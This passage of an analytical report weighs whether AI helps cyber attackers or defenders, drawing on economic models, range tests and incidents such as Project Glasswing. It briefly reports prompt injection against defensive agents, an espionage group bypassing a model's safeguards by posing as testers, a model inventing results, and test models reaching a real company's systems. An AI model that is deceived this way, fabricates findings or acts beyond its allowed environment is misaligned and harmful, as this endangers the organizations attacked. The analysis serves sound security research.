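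The second premise rests on economics as much as speed. Skilled hackers are scarce, so attackers have had to choose between tailored attacks on a few valuable targets and crude automated attacks on thousands. Suppose a tailored attack costs $20,000 in expert labor and works one time in four, so each success costs $80,000. An agent that costs $10 per attempt and succeeds once in 500 attempts costs $5,000 per success. Attacking a dental practice that would pay a $15,000 ransom would then be profitable with the agent, but not with the expert. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Zhuo and colleagues think an agent can be dangerous without being an expert hacker.

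*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) focuses on organizations with lagging defenses, which the loss of this labor bottleneck could affect most. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds the problem of speed, warning of "flash attacks" that compromise a system in minutes, before anyone can respond. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, also conclude that fixed rules and human-centered procedures can no longer keep up. They would let agents handle routine detection and response but leave ambiguous or high-impact decisions to people.

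Attackers might avoid tools that fail unpredictably or give them away. Zhuo and colleagues reply that early phishing kits were unreliable too, and criminals still made money with them. This is a good reply for criminals who can tolerate many failures, and Zhuo and colleagues explicitly limit their threat model to attackers who want money. It is less convincing for spies, who may lose months of work if an AI agent's mistake sets off an alarm.

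### Whether similar AI gives similar protection

The offense-defense balance is the relative advantage of attackers and defenders for a given effort on each side. AI could make both sides far more capable without changing the balance, or it could shift the balance a lot by speeding up a step that only one side needs.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) gives a reason to expect the same AI to help attackers more than defenders. A defender has to build a patch and test it, while an attacker only has to turn the flaw into a working exploit. Suppose an attacker needs 10 days to write an exploit, a software company needs 5 days to write the patch, and its customers need another 20 to test and install it. If the attacker and the company start on the same day, customers are exposed for 15 days. Then both sides get AI that writes code ten times faster. The exploit takes 1 day and the patch half a day,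 but testing and installation still take 20 days because customers such as hospitals can't restart their machines whenever they like. The exposure grows to 19.5 days.

If AI also halved the time for testing and installation, the exposure would fall to 9.5 days. The third premise therefore depends on whether AI speeds up the defender's slowest step. One obstacle, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is that defenders in critical sectors have trouble adopting AI tools because there are no standard ways to check their quality, while attackers don't need such assurance. The report also says the balance between attackers and defenders depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and deployment standards.

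In the model in *The Oracle's Gambit*, defenders' welfare depends on the difference between the two sides' AI capabilities, not on how high both are. That favors giving defenders a head start over giving everyone the same model at once. Some evidence supports a head start. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that large US technology firms with early access to a strong model disclosed many more flaws, with no sign that attackers exploited the additional ones. But those firms had the model before most attackers did, and they are among the best-staffed defenders in the world. The result is weak evidence for how a clinic would fare if it got the same model on the same day as its attackers.

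Zhuo and colleagues propose keeping attacking agents in cyber ranges, isolated copies of real networks where auditors can record everything an agent does. Developers would turn the successful attacks into patches and tests, and use them to train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws. They would release only these defensive agents, rather than give every defender a hacking agent.

This plan has two problems. If closed models tend to leak, as the paper argues when it dismisses access controls, the attacking agents could leak too. It may also be hard to build an agent that only defends. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) gives the example of automated penetration testing, in which software attacks a system to find weak points that a defender could fix or an attacker could exploit.

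### Cheaper defenses and the risks of defensive AI

A defender can also remove whatever the attacker wants to exploit. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) compare this with detection in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper that gives their own views, not those of the Federal Reserve, where they work. A bank might take away a payment agent's power to make large irreversible transfers. Even a more capable attacker can't use a power the agent doesn't have, so the bank makes this change once, whereas detection has to keep improving as attackers do.

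They calculate the total cost of detection, in today's money, by dividing its starting annual cost by the amount by which the discount rate exceeds attackers' annual rate of improvement. For illustration, they use a starting cost of 0.5 and a discount rate of 10 percent. Detection then costs 5 in total if attackers never improve, 8 if they improve by 3.75 percent a year, and 50 if they improve by 9 percent. Removing the dangerous power costs 2 in every case. If attackers improve by 10 percent a year or more, the cost of detection has no finite total.

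As Nagaraj and Lee point out, detection limits harm that a bank can recover from, while removing a risky power prevents harm it can't undo. But a bank has to keep making payments, so it can't remove every such power. It may only be able to reduce the danger, for example by lowering a transfer limit, and then it has to keep working on its defenses as attackers find new ways in. The objection to the fourth premise is therefore strong for some kinds of attack but not all.

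Li and Zhu think perfect prevention is unaffordable, so they would instead design systems that keep essential functions running during an attack and recover quickly. They want AI agents to help with this, but a hospital that can restore its records in an hour doesn't need AI as strong as its attacker's to survive a ransom demand.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that many organizations haven't taken even basic precautions. That weakens the claim that stronger AI is the only option left. It is also a reason to doubt that these organizations would use stronger AI well, since a clinic months behind on its patches probably can't supervise an agent that changes its systems.

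Attackers can exploit defensive AI agents through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email it is checking for malware. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* also describes attackers who slip new flaws into seemingly helpful patches. It cites research in which defending against such an attack cost about a thousand times as much as carrying it out, and automated defenses caught only about 62 percent of the attempts. A company that lets an agent accept patches without human review could become less secure.

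Nagaraj and Lee add a risk that no company can see from its own records. If many banks build their monitoring agents on the same model, one blind spot affects all of them. They also argue that more detection can push a determined attacker toward damage that detection can't stop. They still see a use for defensive AI, mainly in finding and removing dangerous powers before an attack. Whether deploying AI is safer than not deploying it therefore depends on what the AI is allowed to do and who supervises it.

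### How deployment could renew the threat

Defenders' fees help AI developers train their next models, but developers might train those models anyway. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points to separate economic reasons to make AI better at coding, and a model that writes better code will usually be better at finding flaws in it. Showing that defensive deployment drives the cycle would require comparing what developers do with what they would have done without defenders as customers. Volokh's definition of a slippery slope requires the same comparison.

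Wider use could also spread the capability. Thieves have more accounts to steal when a model has a thousand authorized users instead of ten, and rivals have more of its outputs to imitate. Attackers can also study the defenses they meet.

A third pressure comes from other defenders. An attacker who finds one bank well protected may try another, so each bank that deploys strong AI can increase the danger to those that haven't. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, argues that this leads companies to spend too much on their own protection and too little on sharing information about attacks. He presents this as economic reasoning that goes beyond his formal model. If he is right, the pressure to deploy can spread through an industry even when attackers' models aren't improving.

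### How far the comparison with voting goes

A hospital that wants strong AI only because attackers have it ranks the options as Volokh's group 2 does. It most prefers a world without strong AI (position 0), then deploying strong AI itself (position B), and lastly facing attackers' strong AI with weak defenses (position A). This ranking depends on how much harm the hospital assigns to each position. Suppose it assigns 0 points of harm to position 0 and 8 to position A. Deploying strong AI adds 3 points for money spent and new risks and leaves 2 points of harm from attacks, so position B totals 5.

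Suppose better backups cut the harm at A to 4 points. The hospital now prefers A to B and no longer faces pressure to deploy. Without those backups, the hospital, like group 2, accepts B partly because it can't get back to 0, since nobody can recall models that attackers have already copied.

The two cases differ in how people reach B. Defenders who dislike strong AI cannot vote to block it. Even if 90 percent of banks would prefer that no bank deployed it, the other 10 percent can go ahead. If attackers then target the remaining banks, more of them will deploy it too. But a bank can still refuse, while voters who opposed a new law have to obey it once it passes.

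AI developers and security companies also profit from deployment, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the threat. This makes the evidence harder to interpret, though the argument could still be right. Companies would try to sell defensive AI even if attackers had no AI, so rising sales alone can't show that attackers forced anyone to buy it.

### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Richardson developed a model of arms races after observing the causes of the two world wars. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, give his equations as:

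dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of armament, and the left side of each equation is the rate at which that level changes. The reaction terms k and l measure how strongly each country responds to the other's weapons. The restraint terms a and b measure how strongly the cost of each country's own weapons holds it back. The constants g and h represent hostility that doesn't depend on weapons. The race settles if ab is larger than kl, meaning restraint outweighs reaction.

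To apply this to AI, let x be the defenders' deployed capability and y the attackers' capability. The table varies the reactions and keeps both restraint terms at 0.5 and both constants at 1, which are invented values.

| Defenders' reaction (k) | Attackers' reaction (l) | kl | ab | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | Settles with defenders at 4.4 and attackers at 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.25 | Settles with both at 10 |
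| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.25 | Settles with defenders at 110 and attackers at 90 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.25 | Never settles |

In the second row, both sides stop growing at 10 because each adds 4 a year in reaction to the other and 1 from the constant, and loses 5 to its own restraint. In the last row, the reactions are stronger, so each side at 10 adds 6 and 1 and loses 5, for a net growth of 2 a year. At 20 it grows by 3 a year, and the growth keeps speeding up.

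In the first row, the defenders react strongly, but their deployment does not increase the attackers' capability, so the race soon stops. Attackers can force defenders to deploy some AI without starting a slope, so the argument also needs defenders' deployment to make attackers more capable. The third row shows that a race can settle in principle and still become very large.

Faria and Martynyuk add a delay to both the reaction and the restraint terms, and show that an otherwise stable race stops settling once the delay passes a threshold. The two sides then swing above and below their resting levels instead of approaching them. For the second row, the threshold is about 1.75 years, a third of what an earlier analysis had found.

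Richardson's model treats both sides' weapons alike, which fits computer security poorly. One country's missiles threaten the other, but a hospital's AI scanner threatens a criminal gang only by reducing its income. The attackers' reaction term therefore has to stand for copying, leaks and efforts to get around new defenses. The model also measures how much weaponry each side has, not how much damage attackers do, so it can't be used to tell whether a hospital is safer in the first row or the second. It leaves out cheaper defenses and permanent fixes for flaws.

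Nagaraj and Lee, who name Richardson as a predecessor, do include lasting prevention. In their version, defenders keep removing dangerous powers while more capable attackers keep opening up new ones. Prevention that begins while attackers are weak can contain the race, but the same annual effort may fail if it begins after they have become strong. In the table, the reaction and restraint terms alone decide whether the race settles, regardless of where it starts.

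### The arms-race ratio

Bono's model measures the balance directly. It gives the probability q that an attacker breaks in as:

q = q₀h(a) / [q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a)·d·s)]

In this formula, a is the attacker's investment in AI, d is the defender's, and q₀ is the probability of a breach before either side uses AI. The attacker's AI makes attacks stronger, through h(a), and makes the defender's AI less effective, through δ(a). The second effect is the "adversarial discount" of the title. For example, if a defender's AI is good at detection, attackers will invest in evading it.

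The arms-race ratio compares how much a little more attacking AI raises the probability of a breach with how much the same amount of defensive AI lowers it. Before either side has invested, the ratio is α/(δ₀·s), where:

- α is how much the first bit of AI strengthens attacks.
- δ₀ is how effective the defender's AI is before attackers adapt to it.
- s is signal breadth, or how much of the defender's systems its AI receives useful information from.

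If α is 0.6, δ₀ is 0.8 and s is 0.5, all invented values, the ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5, which favors the attacker. Starting from a 20 percent probability of a breach, an extra tenth of a unit of attacking AI raises the probability by about 0.96 percentage points, while an extra tenth of a unit of defensive AI lowers it by about 0.64. If the defender collects better information and s rises to 0.9, the ratio falls to 0.6 divided by 0.72, or 0.83, which favors the defender even though its AI is no stronger. The same addition of defensive AI then lowers the probability by about 1.15 points.

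This advantage shrinks as the defender invests more, because each further unit of defense achieves less than the one before and attackers have more defense to undermine. Suppose one unit of attacking AI reduces the defensive AI to about 71 percent of its original effectiveness. If the attacker has not yet invested, the ratio is 0.83 plus the defender's investment, or 1.33 when the defender has invested half a unit. The defender's AI still lowers the risk of a breach, but the attacker now has more to gain from investing in response.

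Bono thinks the most important factor is whether a defender can combine what it learns from different attack surfaces, the places where someone might break in, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. Suppose a company has ten attack surfaces and a security team of fixed size. The ratio in the second example rises from 0.83 to 8.3 if the team handles each surface separately, but stays at 0.83 if the team can fully use what it sees on one surface to protect the others. If it can do so half as well, the ratio is about 1.5. This is another objection to the fourth premise, because a company might gain more by connecting its existing monitoring systems than by buying a stronger model.

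Under fairly general conditions, the two sides' investments in Bono's model settle at the same levels wherever they start. If attackers can undermine new defenses quickly, those levels are high for both sides, and the attacker still has the advantage.

The model's main omission is that deploying AI for defense can itself make attackers more capable. Bono treats α as the result of frontier AI progress that neither side controls, so a defender's purchases can't increase it by paying for stronger models or spreading them. His model includes attackers' incentive to respond to new defenses, but not how the technology itself grows. It also leaves out any harm the defender's own AI might do and the cost of combining information. Its investments are abstract quantities, not dollars or test scores, so the ratio can show which changes would help a defender but not who is ahead today.

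## What tests and incidents show about AI in attack and defense

Tests on simulated networks and reports of real attacks are a better guide than Bono's model to whether attackers or defenders are ahead today. But they show much more about what AI can do for an attacker than about how well defenders cope without AI, because the main public tests leave out human security teams.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

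In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent for espionage. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the group targeted about thirty organizations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting stolen data. People intervened at only a few decision points.

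Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The model exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, so the operators had to check its work. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source software. The new element was how many targets the group could attack with so little human labor. This supports the economic part of the second premise, which is that defenders without AI can't match the number of attacks.

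The campaign is mixed evidence for the first premise, that nobody can keep capable models from attackers. The operators got past the model's safeguards by falsely claiming that the work was defensive testing. But Anthropic ran the model on its own servers and detected the campaign in September 2025. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer could have seen how the model was being used. The disclosure also doesn't show how many targets the same group would have breached without AI.

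### Results on a weakly defended network

In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published figures on how quickly models were improving at simulated attacks on a company. The best public model completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one eighteen months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. No public model finished the attack. The NCSC also found the models' activity noisy and fairly easy to detect.

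The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model starts with access to the network and can process up to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text and code) per attempt.

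AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first complete attack, in April 2026. The July results in the table come from CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Model | Date | Open-weight? | Average steps completed (of 32) | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | No | 16 | None |
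| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | No | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Yes | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Yes | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading US closed models | July 2026 | No | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

The leading closed models probably included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that both nearly complete the attack.

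The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run network because its designers planted a route through it, nobody is defending it, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second range, which simulates industrial equipment, although it got stuck in that range's ordinary computer systems.

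Token limits in AISI's tests make the models look weaker than they are. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. In a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens because the latest models would otherwise succeed too often for AISI to measure their ability.

### A harder network

AISI then built Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which nearly finishes the easier range, never succeeded. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. With 95 percent confidence, 12 successes in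 12 runs imply that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is above about 78 percent under the same conditions.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median time and cost of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both cost far less than expert labor would. But a 15-hour attack gives a security team time to notice it and disconnect the affected machines. Zero Energy had automatic protection software but no security team, human or AI, so the test can't show whether the models would have gone unnoticed for that long.

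Other conditions also helped the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. A Windows feature that protects login secrets was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. An error in the network's setup gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team.

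Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that AI was improving more slowly at staying hidden than at finding and exploiting flaws. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100 percent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52 percent on evasion, up from 51. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could endanger real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's result, because the two evaluators may define a hardened target differently.

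AI models have also broken into a real company without a criminal's help. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for a test and wrongly believed the test environment was isolated. The models found a previously unknown flaw along the way. The break-in is stronger evidence of their ability than a simulation, because the target wasn't built for a test. It also counts against the fifth premise, that deploying strong AI is less risky than going without it, although *Sovereign by necessity?* blames the people who set up the test rather than the models. Hugging Face used open-weight models in its defense, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

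### How long open-weight models take to catch up

Developers can restrict access to their own models, but an attacker may be able to wait for an open-weight one. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that the company later made the model's parameters available, so anyone with enough hardware can now run a model that has completed The Last Ones.

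Its one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 2 to 40 percent. Even a low rate could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. At 10 percent, 22 independent attempts would give about a 90 percent chance of at least one success. But on a real network, the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

Kimi K3 was much weaker than the leading closed models at the hardest part of exploiting software. CAISI tested models on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's choice on the target, which the leading closed models achieved for 20 flaws on average and Kimi K3 for none.

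AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* measures how far open-weight models lag closed ones by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one. On a set of 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. By the same method, Kimi K3, which averaged 17 steps, is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier.

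If the lag stayed the same, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, would appear between January and April 2027. But AISI cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the unusually large gains that closed models made in April 2026. Kimi K3's failure on all 41 flaws suggests that open-weight models had not made those gains by July.

The tests may make withholding look more effective than it is. The evaluators switched off the closed models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do, whereas anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. An attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards may therefore find a weaker open-weight model more useful. It may also be cheaper, since a full attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2.

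The evidence supports a limited version of the first premise. Developers and governments seem able to delay attackers' access to a given capability by some months, but probably not by many years. Restricted programs such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing are meant to let defenders use those months to fix flaws before attackers get the capability.

### AI that finds and fixes flaws

The third premise, that defensive AI of similar strength closes the gap, has some support from a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, the organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and seven teams' automated systems tried to find and patch them. Together the systems found 77 percent of the planted flaws and patched 61 percent, or about four-fifths of those they found. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

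These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the teams used models from 2025 or earlier. The contest also left out two of a defender's main difficulties: fixing flaws before attackers exploit them, and testing and installing the patches in places such as hospitals.

Defenders have since used AI on systems in daily use:

- Google's Big Sleep agent identified a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in July 2025. Only attackers had known about it, and the developers fixed it before anyone exploited it, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*.
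- AISI searched its own cloud systems and found a dangerous combination of settings that routine review would probably have missed. One model found it for less than £150, and the whole project cost less than £1,000 in model fees.
- UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes a trial in which teams built their own tools around advanced models to check public code. People still had to rank and review the findings and make the repairs.

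The British examples suggest that AI has made flaws easy to find, but people still do much of the work of fixing them. *Sovereign by necessity?* suggests that the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organizations can fix them. A defender who has found 500 flaws but not fixed them isn't much safer than before, and is worse off if attackers can find the same flaws.

Defensive AI may also save money. IBM found in a 2024 survey that the average breach cost over $2 million less at organizations that used AI and automation extensively in security than at those that didn't. But IBM sells such products, and organizations that can afford them probably have better security in other ways too.

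### A contest with the same AI on both sides

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) compared attack and defense more directly in *Cybersecurity AI*. They ran 23 matches on a hacking-contest platform, each between two teams with identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one agent to attack the opponent's machine and another to defend its own, and all the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. A match lasted 15 minutes, and a team lost points if its services stopped working.

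The 23 matches produced 46 team results. The table shows how the defenders' success rate depends on what counts as a successful defense.

| Outcome | Teams (of 46) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker broke into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| The defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| The defender patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| The defender did both, and nobody broke in | 7 | 15.2% |

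By the loosest standard, defenders succeeded almost twice as often as attackers, a statistically significant difference. When defenders also had to keep services running, their success rate fell slightly below the attackers'. Defending agents often interrupted a service by changing settings unrelated to any flaw, which a hospital might consider as bad as a minor attack.

The study found no significant difference between attack and defense under the stricter standards, but that doesn't prove they were equal. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap between attack (28.3 percent) and defense (23.9 percent) runs from a 14-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers. Reliably detecting a true difference of 10 points would take about 300 results on each side.

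The design favored each side in different ways. Defenders had full control of their own machines from the start, and 15 minutes was too short for many attacks that need several stages. But attackers faced no penalty for being noisy, and defenders had no security team to help them. People had to redirect some of the agents, so the contest wasn't fully automatic. Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software, took part in the study, and the paper recommends that defenders adopt that software.

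### Defenses that need no frontier model

The fourth premise, that no cheaper defense closes the gap, fits poorly with the record of real intrusions. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, which relays TechCrunch, describes several incidents since September 2026 in which attackers used autonomous AI tools. The NCSC said the attackers relied on simple weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords and systems exposed to the internet, and did not need new flaws or known unpatched ones. Earlier AI-driven campaigns did exploit unpatched systems, along with default passwords and exposed services.

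Similarly, in the NCSC's annual report, 88 percent of incidents among large organizations began through public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote services, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. These routes are familiar, but basic precautions wouldn't necessarily have closed all of them. For example, an attacker can use a new flaw in a public-facing application, and AI can make phishing messages more convincing.

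AI makes old weaknesses more dangerous. The NCSC warned that attackers can now find in minutes a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years. A company with a guessable password used to have some protection because few attackers had time to look for it. Replacing the password with a passkey, a secret key stored on the user's device, removes that weakness no matter how many AI agents are looking.

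Installing patches faster can also reduce exposure more than using a stronger model. In the earlier example, an attacker with AI needs 1 day to write an exploit. A software company without AI needs 5 days to write the patch, and its customers take 20 more to install it, so they are exposed for 24 days. Giving the company AI that writes the patch in half a day reduces the exposure to 19.5 days. If the company still has no AI but its customers install the patch in 2 days, the exposure falls to 6 days.

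Memory-safe programming languages prevent a class of flaws in which a program reads or writes parts of memory that it shouldn't. Google began writing more of Android's new code in these languages, without rewriting most of the old code, and reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent. But the change took years, and memory-safe languages don't fix weak passwords, so they would not have stopped the intrusions that the NCSC described in November.

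After the Zero Energy result, Haigh recommended measures that he acknowledged were not new, such as taking unnecessary systems off the internet, protecting administrators' accounts, keeping tested backups and watching for suspicious activity. But he also told organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, which is hard for a hospital that has to test each patch before restarting its machines. Some organizations may need AI to work that fast, although the contest between agents shows how easily an automated repair can interrupt a service.

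## Limiting the strongest models to chosen users

Restricted release, which gives a strong model only to chosen users, is position A in the cyber case. It can fail because attackers get hold of the model or bypass its safeguards, and a government may then want tighter control over who uses it. It can also fail because attackers find an equally good model elsewhere. Withholding the original from ordinary defenders then protects hardly anyone, so the developer has a reason to release it widely, which is position B. The pressures for tighter control and for wider release both appeared in 2026.

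### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown software flaws and write exploits for them on its own. The company did not offer it to the public. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security.

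Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, explains the reasoning for limiting access. No company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, but several would soon have models just as capable. Anthropic wanted to use the time before then to repair the most important software. Repairing a widely used program protects everyone who installs the repair, so a few dozen well-chosen partners could make many people safer.

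After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. The model also helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer at a partner bank.

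These organizations were working on their own code. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. The table tracks the flaws found in those projects from discovery to repair.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the model found | 23,019 |
| Those the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Highly rated flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
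| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real flaws that people also rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported high or critical flaws with a patch | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic reported unchecked at maintainers' request. About nine in ten of the checked findings were real, so false alarms weren't the main problem. But only 14 percent of the serious flaws Anthropic reported had a patch.

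Anthropic gave three reasons. It was still early in the 90 days that finders usually allow before they publish a flaw. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so the count of patched flaws was probably too low. Maintainers also had more reports than they could handle. They took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

### Few repairs by November

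By autumn, the 90 days had passed for the early reports, but few repairs had been recorded. The September figures below come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), and the November figures from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Both sets cover flaws of every severity, unlike the May figure of 75 patches.

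| Flaws in open-source projects | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries in Anthropic's public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported but not fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |

In about two months, the ledger gained 15 repairs, while the number of reported but unrepaired flaws more than doubled. The 217 repairs are about 4 percent of the 5,276 flaws that had proved valid and unique. They are less than 1 percent of everything the model found, but that comparison is unfair because people haven't checked most of the findings.

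Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, but he was counting Anthropic's own entries. The ledger may lag behind the actual repairs, since Anthropic did not update it between late May and early September, but it shows an average of about 31 recorded repairs a month over seven months. At that rate, maintainers would need 13 years to fix the 4,866 flaws already waiting. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, so restricting a model gives maintainers far less time than they would need.

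Companies that own the code they are checking patch flaws much faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. That is nearly ten times the number of open-source repairs recorded in seven months with Mythos. Who is responsible for the code seems to affect repairs more than which model searches it.

In October Anthropic announced a much larger total of at least 129,000 verified flaws, which its partners had found between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The number comes from Anthropic's survey of a limited group of partners and includes flaws whether or not they had been fixed.

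### Schneier's objections

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move." He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, pointed out that almost nobody had patched the flaws, and complained that Anthropic expected people to trust its claims without seeing the details.

His first objection is the hardest to judge, because his short post gives no test results. In a Guardian article quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026), he argued that other models have similar abilities when they run inside more sophisticated harnesses, the software that directs a model's work. Anthropic accepts that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but claims they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. Mozilla's result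 supports Anthropic's claim, though the comparison between the two browser versions wasn't controlled.

The later figures support his second objection. On the third, Anthropic has a good reason to keep descriptions of unfixed flaws secret, since attackers could use them. That reason doesn't justify withholding totals, and outsiders such as Garrity have since used the ledger to check some of those totals.

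### How unfixed flaws can help attackers

A long list of unfixed flaws becomes dangerous when attackers can learn what is on it or find the same flaws themselves. The flaws exist before anyone finds them, and a report that sat unread in a maintainer's inbox would do no harm if nobody else could ever discover the flaw it described.

Leaks are one way this happens. In November 2026 the research firm Calif disclosed a serious flaw in Java, a widely used programming language, early because the details had already leaked. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the same thing had happened to the firm a month before with PHP, another language. The Java developers released a fix that afternoon, but a volunteer with hundreds of waiting reports might take much longer. If each of the 4,866 unfixed flaws had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking in a given month, a rate invented for illustration,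 attackers would learn of about five a month.

Attackers with a similar model don't need a leak. In mid-October OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. According to Hackaday, the model produced 948 working exploits that would give an ordinary user full control of a machine, for about $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 each. During the ten-day search, other people patched more than 100 flaws of the same kind. Several groups were evidently searching the same code at once, and criminals could do so too.

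Systems can stay vulnerable after a patch is finished. Also in mid-October, the Linux kernel's developers fixed a flaw that could let outsiders take over some servers. On 31 October, two major versions of Linux, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still didn't have the fix, and a researcher had already noticed scans that seemed to be looking for vulnerable machines. Hackaday had seen no mass attacks by then.

A flood of reports can also delay the most important repairs. Suppose maintainers can fix 10 flaws a month and receive 100 reports, five of them about flaws that attackers would use. If they take the reports in random order, they will probably fix one of the five every two months. If they can tell which five matter, they can fix all five in the first month.

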